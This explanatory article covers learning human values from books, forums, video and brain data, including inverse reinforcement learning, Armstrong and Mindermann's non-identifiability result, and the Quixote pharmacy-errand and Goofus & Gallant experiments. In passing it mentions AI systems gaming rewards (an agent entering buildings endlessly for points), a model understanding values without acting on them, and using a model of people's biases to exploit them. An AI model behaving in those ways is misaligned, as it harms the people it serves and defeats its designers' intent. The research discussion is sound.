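# Inferring human values from books, online discourse, video and brain data for AI training

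## The proposal to learn human values from recorded data

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, instead of having programmers specify it. One version uses evidence that people have already produced for other reasons, such as novels, histories, arguments on internet forums, films, home video and brain scans. This approach is appealing because nobody has a complete list of what people care about, but an enormous amount of material shows people acting, judging one another and complaining.

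The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued in a short 2015 essay for the website Edge that machines should learn human values, partly from records of human behavior. Russell wrote that AI researchers had worked hard on machines that pursue a goal well but had left the choice of goal to others. A very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could do great damage, so the machine ought to learn the goal too. Russell thought this feasible partly because there is so much written and filmed information about what people do "and, crucially, about our attitudes to those actions". Quanta Magazine's interview with Russell, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), gives a more concrete version, in which books, films and the web show "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

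This argument depends mainly on records of people's attitudes to what others do. If a system had only a log of events in which people take things that belong to others, it could learn that people like having things, and perhaps when and where theft is common, but not that most people think theft is wrong. If the log also included the owner's anger, the arrest, and the neighbour who lies to the police because the thief's children were hungry, it would be evidence about property, fairness and need. Records are full of such reactions. Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, told a TED audience that most writing concerns "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". The Edge essay compares inferring values from such records with customary international law, which lawyers derive from what states habitually do out of a sense of obligation, and not from habit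 alone.

Reactions also need interpreting, because they reveal the attitudes of whoever was in a position to react. "Who goes to jail", for example, is evidence of what a state chose to punish, and states have jailed people for their religion and for whom they slept with.

Russell conceded that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, that values vary from region to region, and that nobody knew how much harm a small error in the learned values might do in a very capable machine. As a precaution, he suggested starting with very broad assumptions about what people might want, making the machine averse to risk, and having it talk to people at length and explore their literature and history before it does anything serious.

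### Values, preferences and norms

In the 2017 talk, Russell uses "values" loosely to mean whatever a person would prefer their life to be like. Psychologists usually mean something narrower, and the difference matters when anyone tries to measure values.

A value is a lasting standard, such as honesty, that a person uses to judge what is good or worth pursuing. A passing wish, such as wanting a sandwich, is not a value. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which a person may state or show in a choice. A norm is a shared rule of conduct. Descriptive norms concern what people commonly do, while injunctive norms concern what they commonly approve or disapprove of.

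All of these differ in the case of theft from Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment on the problem. Visitors were taking an estimated ton or more of fossilised wood every month, mostly in small pieces. Taking a piece showed a preference for having the souvenir. Some of those visitors later posted the wood back, often with profuse apologies, and the park had a large "conscience pile" of it. Presumably they held a value that their conduct had violated.

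To test the two kinds of norm, the researchers placed 20 marked pieces of wood along each of three paths, put up a sign at the entrance, and counted how many pieces were missing two hours later. They did this with different signs on weekends over five weeks, with 2,655 visitors. When the sign said that many past visitors had removed wood (a descriptive norm), 7.92% of the pieces disappeared. When it asked people not to remove wood (an injunctive norm), 1.67% did. About 5% disappeared with each of two gentler signs, one asking visitors to leave the wood and the other saying that the vast majority of past visitors had left it.

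Facts about what people do and what they approve of can push conduct in opposite directions, and a system that confuses the two will misjudge both. The wording of the signs can also mislead, because "many visitors have taken wood" and "the vast majority have left it" can both be true of the same park. Which one a system learns would depend on whether it reads reports of theft or watches everybody on the path.

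To compare people's values, researchers need a common list, and a widely used one comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) describes basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The original list has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one knows) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that share a motive, such as achievement and power, next to each other and values that tend to conflict, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides.

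The 2012 paper divides the same circle into 19 narrower values and tests them on 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not. A system that recorded only how much someone cares about "security" would miss this difference. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) sets out the ten-value version for a large cross-national survey, which gives researchers human answers to compare with a model's output.

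Recorded data does not settle what an AI system should aim at. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes between the preferences people show, the preferences they would have if they were well informed and reasoned well, and their interests, meaning what makes a life go well. Records contain only the preferences people show. Anyone who wants the informed kind has to correct the data using a rule that comes from outside it. Even informed preferences may be cruel or self-destructive, so the paper concludes that further limits on the system may be necessary.

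### From a record to a ranking

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps: identifying which values are at stake, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining many people's rankings. Its running example is a government that wants pandemic rules its citizens can accept.

Identifying the relevant values comes first because general lists of values fit particular disputes badly. In a pandemic, freedom and safety matter a great deal and hedonism perhaps less. Liscio and colleagues propose that the affected people help draw up the list, which experts usually write alone. A mistake at this stage carries through to the end, since a value missing from the list cannot be ranked.

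Estimation means working out how much each person cares about each value on the list. Conduct alone is weak evidence, because someone who stays at home during an outbreak may fear illness, respect the rules or dislike parties. Liscio and colleagues therefore want to use people's justifications along with their actions. This is close to Russell's point about attitudes, except that here people are explaining their own conduct. Rankings also change with circumstances, so a person who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

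There is more than one defensible way to aggregate many rankings into one. Suppose five people place themselves on a scale from 0 (safety above all) to 10 (freedom above all), four of them at 2 and one at 6. A utilitarian rule, which minimizes the total distance to everyone, gives 2, the majority's position. An egalitarian rule, which minimizes the distance to the furthest person, gives 4. The egalitarian rule protects the minority but is easy to manipulate. If the dissenter falsely reports a 10, the egalitarian consensus moves to 6, the dissenter's true position, while the utilitarian result stays at 2. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can shift a consensus in this way. They also note that a single consensus may represent nobody if people fall into two or more clusters.

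Liscio and colleagues doubt that software can infer human values from behavioural data alone. People are often unaware of their own priorities until a concrete case forces them to choose, so the data may not reveal those priorities. They therefore want people to reflect and deliberate at every step. Their short paper proposes a framework and does not test this argument by experiment, but the argument is still a serious objection to any plan that relies only on recorded data.

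### Where the data enters an AI system

For a language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, recorded data can come in at three points.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next word in very large amounts of text. For example, a story might describe a man who finds a wallet and keeps it, and whose sister then stops speaking to him. Learning to predict this text well involves learning that sisters may react this way to theft. The model picks up this attitude without anyone labeling the man's conduct as wrong, and it picks up the attitudes in a swindler's memoir the same way.

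Training on labelled judgments is more direct. Developers pair a description of the man's conduct with a verdict, such as "wrong" or "acceptable", and train a model to produce the verdict. The verdicts may come from paid annotators or from strangers voting online. The model learns how those particular people judge the kinds of cases they saw.

In preference training, a person or another model compares two outputs and picks the better one. Developers often train a reward model to predict these picks, then use its scores to train the main model. The judge may follow written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) lists dozens, including one to pick the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The principle doesn't specify what such a person would say. A language model acting as the judge has to infer this largely from its pretraining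 data, so old books and forum threads influence this stage too, even when developers add no new records.

Knowing what people value is different from acting on it, and the three kinds of training do not contribute equally to the two. Russell wants robots to learn people's desires without adopting them. For example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want any itself. The 2017 talk also describes a passport official who takes bribes to pay for their children's schooling. The robot should understand the motive and help with the school fees without taking bribes itself.

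The more worrying case is a model that understands human values but doesn't act on them. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand a victim's values very well. Training a model to predict text encourages it to represent what people approve of, since that helps predict the next word, but nothing in the prediction task requires the model to behave in ways people approve of. Preference training does shape the model's behavior, through ratings of its outputs.

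Training on human writing does not guarantee that a model will make human-like choices. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave language models a cognitive science task in which participants choose their own goals, and the models chose differently from people. Choosing goals in a learning task is very different from moral conduct, so the result is suggestive at most. But it is a reason to test what a model chooses separately from what it can report about people.

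### Records and conversation

Russell's name for learning goals from conduct is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score and looks for behaviour that raises it; the inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for the score that would explain it. In its Bayesian form the calculation is

$$P(v \mid b) \propto P(b \mid v)\,P(v)$$

where $v$ is a candidate set of values and $b$ is the observed behaviour. $P(v)$ is how plausible those values were beforehand, and $P(b \mid v)$ is how likely a person with those values would be to behave that way. This second term needs a model of how people turn values into conduct, mistakes included.

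The method works on recordings because it only requires observing people, whereas an assistance game requires a human who interacts with the machine. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a game in which the human knows what they want, but the machine does not, and the machine's only job is to bring it about. The machine can ask questions, and the human can teach because they know the machine is learning. For example, a person showing a robot around a kitchen might open every cupboard to explain where things are. A robot that took this for ordinary coffee-making would wrongly conclude that opening every cupboard is part of making coffee.

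Russell treats the two as complementary. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says that novels and other books supply a general starting estimate of what people prefer (the $P(v)$ above). Interactions with one person then refine it, for example by revealing that the user is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump.

An archive covers far more people than any developer could interview, including the dead, and none of them were adjusting their behaviour for a machine. But a system that learns only from an archive cannot ask follow-up questions, so an ambiguous act in an old diary may never be clarified. An interactive system can ask, but it can also change the preferences it is supposed to be learning.

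*The heterogeneity of human value types*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a "digital value corpus" of every book, film, surveillance video, search query, purchase and vote. The post's author suspects that a superintelligent system could in principle recover the full structure of human values from it, but asks how anyone would know that the system had got them right. Real collections are much smaller and far from random samples, so anyone who infers values from one needs to answer four questions.

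- Who appears in it? Russell, asked about this after the 2017 talk, said that books are very biased and mostly concern kings, princes and elite white men.
- What is missing? People seldom write about the wallet they handed in without a second thought, so a value that almost everyone acts on may leave less of a trace than one they fight over.
- What did the author or poster stand to gain? The forum post points out that people rarely show off about whether they prefer a window seat, and often do about politics and religion.
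- What does the measurement actually capture? A click records attention, which a viewer may give to something they detest, and a brain scanner that tracks blood oxygen is a step removed even from the activity of neurons.

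## Why the same evidence fits different values

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a score, called a reward function, that would explain a person's behaviour. The function gives each action in each situation a number, which is higher the more the person likes the action or its immediate result. Andrew Ng and Russell introduced the method in 2000. Economists had already built a very similar method to study consumers and firms, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have ended up with nearly the same equations.

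The method can work at scale. Researchers fitted a reward function to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of the method. A reward function is more useful than a record of routes because it can rank a road that nobody in the data has driven.

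Nobody chooses perfectly, so the method needs a model of imperfect choice. The usual one is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action, and $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes that action in that situation. $Q(s,a)$ is how much the action is worth to the person, counting its later consequences. The sum runs over every available action $a'$, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how consistently the person picks the better option: at zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best. (What an action is "worth" here is closer to a preference than to a value in the psychologists' sense.)

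This model allows for random slips but not for systematic biases. To include those, the Bayesian formula from the previous section needs another term:

$$P(v \mid b) \propto P(v) \sum_{m} P(b \mid v, m)\,P(m)$$

The symbols $v$ (values), $b$ (behaviour) and $P(v)$ mean the same as before, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The new symbol $m$ is a candidate account of how the person's values lead to their behaviour, including their $\beta$, biases and false beliefs. $P(m)$ is how plausible that account was beforehand, assuming that biases and values are independent, and $P(b \mid v, m)$ is the probability that someone with those values and biases would behave as observed. The sum is over all the candidate accounts.

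### The midnight scroller

Suppose that a person in bed at midnight can either scroll on a phone or go to sleep, and scrolls on 73% of nights. Let $d$ be how much more the person values scrolling than sleep. Let $k$ be any additional pull toward scrolling that isn't part of what they value, such as habit or a feed that never ends. With two options, the choice model reduces to

$$P(\text{scroll}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(d + k))}$$

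Several very different people fit the 73%:

| Explanation | $\beta$ | $d$ | $k$ | $P(\text{scroll})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values scrolling more than sleep | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Values sleep more, but feels a strong pull to scroll | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Values scrolling much more, but chooses erratically | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Values sleep more, and tends to pick the worse option | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.73 |

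An app that wants to serve this person should keep the feed running in some of these cases and switch it off in others.

Watching for longer doesn't help distinguish the four explanations. A hundred nights would be enough to estimate the scrolling rate to within about nine percentage points, and ten thousand nights to within one. But the rate depends only on $\beta(d+k)$, so a better estimate of the rate doesn't help separate $\beta$, $d$ and $k$. Any given log of nights is equally probable under all four explanations, so an observer who starts out thinking that the reluctant scroller is twice as likely as the contented one will still think so after ten thousand nights.

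A mistake about $\beta$ alone is comparatively mild. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a demonstrator is more or less random than the learner assumes, the inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by a constant. One person's ranking of options stays the same, but the mistake matters more when adding up many people's preferences, because an erratic person will seem to care less than a consistent one.

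How much an observer can infer depends heavily on the choice model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn which option is best but not how much better it is. If the observer assumes that the viewer's choices approach the exponential model above, the observer can also learn how much better it is.

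Watching the scroller make a different choice is more informative. If they leave the phone in the kitchen at nine in the evening, this suggests that they value sleep and know the phone will tempt them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this kind of reasoning into a program. Their simulated agents discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds. Such an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. One agent heads for a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

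The program infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, and the program still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A model that did not allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The 0.59 depends on the program's starting assumptions, and it rises if those assumptions give a lower probability to very random choice.

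The usual interpretation of the phone in the kitchen also depends on the assumption that people judge better at nine than at midnight. Both choices would also fit the opposite interpretation, in which an exaggerated fear of being tired biases the nine o'clock decision and the midnight scrolling shows what the person really wants, though most people would find this perverse.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

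Even perfectly rational behaviour leaves some ambiguity about what a person values. A commuter who crosses the same bridge every morning may want to get to the office or may like crossing the bridge. Rawat and Rust note that one can always fit behaviour perfectly by assuming that the person likes each action exactly as much as they tend to do it, with the reward equal to the logarithm of the action's probability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity is part of the problem itself, not a fault in any estimation method. But if the bridge closes, the commuter who wants to reach the office will find another way there. More generally, observing a person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the choice model is right.

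Irrational behaviour has no such remedy. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which has shaped much of the later debate. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and the "planner" $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. Together, $p$ and $R$ produce a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so that $p(R) = \pi$. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect knowledge of $\pi$, so further observation could add nothing.

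The observer still cannot rule out any reward function, because any $R$ fits the evidence when paired with a planner $p$ that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$. Choosing $R$ badly can also lead to very large losses. Whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which the AI loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake.

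A natural response is that these pairs are silly and that a sensible observer would look for the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Most of the paper is about why this fails. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and gives three absurd pairs that are all very short. Applied to the scroller, they are:

- The person wants nothing and just carries out a fixed routine, which includes scrolling.
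- The person wants, at every moment, to do precisely what they then do, and does it.
- The person wants, at every moment, to avoid precisely what they then do, and always fails.

The proof that the three absurd pairs are short starts from the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. A program can run that pair's planner on its reward function to get the policy $\pi$, and a few more lines turn $\pi$ into any of the absurd pairs. For example, the second pair needs only a reward function that gives 1 for the action $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for everything else, plus a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair, so a preference for simplicity barely counts against it.

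The same reasoning produces a more worrying pair of accounts. If we start with the correct account of a person, biases included, we can reverse the sign of every number in the reward function and have the planner minimise instead of maximise. The new account predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program is about as long, since an instruction to minimise is about as simple as one to maximise. But an AI that tried to maximise the reversed rewards would aim for whatever the person most wanted to avoid.

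Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that the account people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue partly that a reasonable account has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to explain why, and by how much for each person.

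This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A critic can object that the same reasoning applies to physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law that lists everything that happens, but few people think this stops scientists from preferring simple laws. The reasonable account of a person might also be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The absurd pairs are built from that behaviour, so they would then be slightly longer.

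The reply is that the two tasks differ. A physicist who could predict everything, even the outcomes of experiments nobody ran, would have little left to find out, but an observer who could predict everything a person would do would still have to decide which of those actions were mistakes. This seems right, and the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the reasonable account is as simple as its defenders hope, its opposite is about as simple.

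### Assumptions that break the tie

Inferring a person's values from their behaviour requires assumptions that neither observation nor a preference for simple explanations can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives modest examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational" and the statement that a particular case of anchoring (letting an irrelevant number affect a judgment) is a bias. The first rules out a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want. For the scroller, it might be enough to assume that people choose better when the temptation is in another room.

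In his own research, Armstrong looks for evidence inside the person. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which beats anything Bob is likely to have, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has an even better hand. These motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If someone could look inside Alice's head and see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, they could tell which motive she had.

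The later programme would start from the small comparisons people make when they imagine how things might go, such as "I'd rather not walk down that alley, in case someone mugs me". Each comparison gets a weight based on how strongly the person feels it. People also have views about their own preferences (the scroller may wish they didn't want to scroll), and these raise or lower the weights. The programme then combines the weighted comparisons into one ranking. To find comparisons a person hasn't yet made, one would ask short hypothetical questions, because long exchanges could give people preferences they never had.

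This escapes the theorem because it uses more than behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that it still relies on a normative assumption, since somebody has to decide that these inner judgments count as preferences. It also requires a way to tell what a given brain state is about, which nobody has in general.

What people say about their conduct is much easier to get. If the scroller complains every morning about having stayed up, that is some evidence for the two-unit pull. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested treating what people do and what they approve of as two channels with different biases. People's underlying preferences should show up in both, so differences between the channels would help to locate the biases. For instance, people typically act with more impatience than they endorse. Martin expected this approach to still need some explicit labels for what counts as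 a bias, though perhaps far fewer.

Stated approval is also distorted, because people like to sound disciplined. The theorem applies to speech too, since speech is a kind of behavior. One of the simplest explanations of the scroller's behavior is that they are perfectly rational, love scrolling, and complain about it to get sympathy.

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples give an AI a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and fiction because it now understands what they describe. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a matter of taste. The AI then forms a category that matches "preference" on the examples but not elsewhere, and making the AI more intelligent doesn't fix this.

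In practice, people infer one another's preferences every day despite these theoretical obstacles. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain the paths of the two doughnut-shop agents. The participants had already seen the agent favour the cafe twice, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, reports recovering people's values from their choices, with calibrated uncertainty.

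Neither result conflicts with the theorem, because both models specify in advance how motives lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people succeed at inferring motives from choices, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Programmers can supply such assumptions, and the evidence suggests that they should. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a system learn people's biases from data. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the losses from the approximations needed to make the biases learnable outweighed the gains from learning them. They recommended combining data with what is already known about human biases.

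So the practical reply is probably good enough for restaurants and route planning. Language models also learn from text full of people explaining one another's behavior, which gives some reason to expect the optimistic scenario in familiar situations. The reply is weaker where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Someone who gives up a career for a religious order may look biased to one observer and admirable to another. The developer's choice of assumptions will decide between these views, however much data there is about the person. A model of someone's biases also shows how to exploit them, a danger that Rebecca Gorman and Armstrong have examined.

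### Whether there are stable values to find

Some writers on AI safety doubt that people have definite values to find, which the discussion so far has assumed. They regard "human values" as a convenient way of describing behaviour that can vary between observers, just as one observer might count a ridge with three summits as one mountain and another might count three. If they are right, a person has no true values for an AI to discover.

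There is decent evidence that people's behavior and their reports of their values depend on circumstances. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson arranged for seminary students on their way to give a talk to pass a man slumped in their path. About 63% of those with time to spare helped, but only about 10% of those in a hurry did. Knowing whether someone was late would have been more useful for predicting whether they helped than knowing that they were training for the ministry. People's reports of their values can change too, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed the answers. Someone asked to choose between tea and coffee may have no preference beforehand, and may invent one that depends on how the question is asked.

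Armstrong concedes much of this but continues the research programme, which aims to construct an adequate summary of a person's preferences. Armstrong therefore prefers to speak of "synthesising" preferences. There may be many acceptable summaries, but none should permit a disaster. A summary that included the person's strong wish not to see everyone killed would be unlikely to justify that outcome.

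This seems to be the right response to the stronger form of scepticism. The seminary study shows that hurry affects conduct, which is a reason to include hurry in the model. It doesn't show that the students were indifferent to suffering. Some preferences, such as not wanting one's children hurt, stay the same across nearly every mood and wording. But the sceptics are right that there may be no fact about whether a person "really" prefers tea, and that a synthesis of preferences depends on choices of method. If a person wants different things when drunk and sober, someone has to decide which preferences to use. No independent list of true values exists to check the result against, so an inferred value should be recorded with the circumstances in which the person showed it.

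### Sentences as evidence

Most of the records developers use are text, and writing a sentence is a kind of action, so the Bayesian formula applies unchanged. Here $b$ is the sentence, and $m$ also includes what the writer was trying to do with it.

Someone who posts "sleep is for the weak" at one in the morning may sincerely think rest is overrated. A junior employee may post it to impress a boss who reads the feed. A parent of a newborn may post it as a joke while badly wanting eight hours in bed. Someone else may be repeating their boss's slogan to condemn it, perhaps without quotation marks because everyone in the group knows where it comes from.

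A sentence's literal meaning can even suggest the wrong value. Suppose people who look down on sleep post this sentence on one night in a hundred, while exhausted people who long for sleep post it as a joke on three nights in a hundred. Seeing the post should then triple the odds that the writer is one of the exhausted people. A system that counts sentences praising sleeplessness would treat each joke as evidence for the opposite of what its writer wants. Ordinary irony can therefore produce the same reversed reward function as a strange planner.

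Readers usually sort this out from context, such as the writer's earlier posts, the replies, and what the writer stood to gain. Armstrong gives the example of a remark attributed to Herodotus that ranks civil strife as far worse than war, and war as worse than peace. A sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since. But using context this way already requires some idea of what jokes, boasts and lies are, and that can't all come from the sentence being interpreted. Training on millions of conversations exposes a language model to how people respond to jokes and boasts, so it should interpret the newborn's parent well enough. It is less reliable when people disagree about whether a remark was a joke, as when the writer of a cruel remark calls it one and the target does not.

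## Books and stories

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed using novels, fables and histories to teach AI systems the unstated rules of a culture. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), Riedl wrote that humanity would ideally come with a user manual for a computer to scan, but that nobody could write one that covered every situation. Societies do have many stories in which characters keep or break the rules. Some are openly about a rule, such as the tale of George Washington confessing to chopping down a cherry tree, which is about honesty. Others, such as thrillers, show rules in passing, when the hero eats in a restaurant or talks to a stranger.

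In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison propose that an AI system could learn values by reading stories.

The proposal treats protagonists as examples to follow. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since somebody has to decide whose conduct to imitate. It works for most fables but fails for much serious fiction. For example, a system that copied the hero of *Crime and Punishment* would learn to murder. Readers draw a different lesson from his later guilt and confession, but a system would need some of the understanding it was supposed to get from the stories to do the same.

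### The pharmacy errand

Georgia Tech's announcement of the research gives the example of a robot asked to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The quickest way may be to grab the medicine and run, but people usually wait in line and pay. Riedl and Harrison wanted the robot to learn to wait and pay from stories about people running the same errand.

Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, describe the system they built, called Quixote. The full method goes as follows.

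1. Many people each write a short account of a typical trip to the pharmacy. An earlier Georgia Tech system, Scheherazade, gathers such accounts from paid workers online.
2. Software groups sentences that mean nearly the same thing, such as "she handed over the cash" and "he paid the pharmacist", into a single event. It drops sentences that fit no group and works out the orders in which events can happen. The result is a graph of the ways the errand can go. Quixote lays these out as a branching tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is one acceptable story.
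3. Someone matches each event in the tree to an action that the robot can take, and Quixote attaches a reward to it.
4. The robot, or a simulated version of it, practises by trial and error until it finds the course of action that earns the most reward.

In the published experiment the reward for an action was

$$R = \begin{cases} 10\,f(e) & \text{if the action brings about } e \text{, the next event in a story} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

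where $f(e)$ is the fraction of the stories that contain the event $e$. Suppose an honest errand passes through six events that appear in every story, with 20 ordinary moves in between. It earns 60 − 20 = 40 points. Robbing the pharmacy appears in none of the stories, so a robber loses a point with every move. Arriving home with the loot earns nothing either, because the robber never reached the point in the tree where going home comes next.

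The tree also prevents a simpler kind of cheating, because Quixote rewards an event only when it moves the story forward. People in stories often walk through doors, and an agent that earned points every time it entered a building could go in and out forever.

Harrison and colleagues distinguish Quixote from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would reproduce the examples. Quixote only needs a reward function whose best course of action falls within the range of acceptable stories.

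They tested it in Pharmacy World, a simple grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. Weak drugs cost money. Strong drugs are better but also require a prescription, and a medical examination fails to produce one a quarter of the time. The agent can get most items by dealing with the people who have them or by stealing them.

After 200,000 practice runs, the agent went to the clinic for an examination, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic gave it no prescription, it tried the doctor, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. It stole nothing. (It did not queue either, as Pharmacy World has no queues. The wait in line comes from the press release.)

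The experiment tested only part of the four-step method. Harrison and colleagues wrote all 213 stories themselves, saying that earlier work had already studied the merging step, and they matched events to actions by hand. They chose a base reward of 10 because it worked, and they expect other environments to need different values. So people did the hardest part of learning from books, which is understanding free-form text and relating it to the situation at hand.

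Another problem is that $f(e)$ measures how often storytellers mention an event, not how much it matters. Riedl points out that people leave out whatever they expect their audience to know. If most storytellers leave out the customer paying because it seems obvious, paying will earn little reward, and many of the stories will go straight from asking for the drugs to walking home with them. Harrison and colleagues rely on the merging step to fill in such gaps, but it can only restore events that at least some storytellers mentioned.

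The reward doesn't represent the pharmacist's interests or the reasons theft is wrong. The agent avoids stealing because no story in the tree contains it, and the same procedure applied to stories about successful robbers would produce a robber. Such an agent also has little guidance in situations the stories don't cover. Vice's *AI can learn values from reading* quotes Riedl and Harrison conceding that extreme circumstances might still lead to behaviour that looks psychotic.

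### Goofus and Gallant

Quixote needed people to supply stories in which everyone behaves acceptably. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, instead used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. In each instalment, its two boys face the same everyday situation. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly, so the character's name labels the behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable.

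Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older ones because manners had changed. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a model could not simply learn that Goofus is bad. They trained several models on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best, Google's 2018 language model BERT, classified 90.8% of the test sentences correctly. Without training on the comic, it classified 61.4% correctly. Twenty people who tried the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time.

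The correct answer was whatever the comic's writers had intended, and BERT was trained on nearly 700 examples of their work. It may have learned their habits of phrasing as well as norms, so its lead over the human participants doesn't mean that it understood manners better than they did.

A better test is whether the training helps with other texts. Frazier and colleagues used *Plotto*, a 1928 book of ready-made plot events for writers, and fan-written plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. One *Plotto* character forges a friend's signature to escape debt, and another tries to clear a friend accused of a crime. Online workers in the United States labelled the conduct in each event as normal or abnormal.

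| Test text | Always giving the commoner label | Best model trained on the comic alone | Best model after extra training on the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | about 51% | 90.8% | n/a |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

Frazier and colleagues describe the transfer as strong evidence that the comic gives a model useful prior knowledge about norms, but this seems overstated. About 74% of the *Plotto* sentences had the same label (see the first column of figures, calculated from the reported error rates), so a program that always gave that label would have been as accurate as the comic-trained BERT. BERT did distinguish the sentences better than guessing would, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 on the comic. On the science fiction, it beat the constant answer by about ten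 points. For both texts, though, a model got most of what it needed from a modest number of labels for that text.

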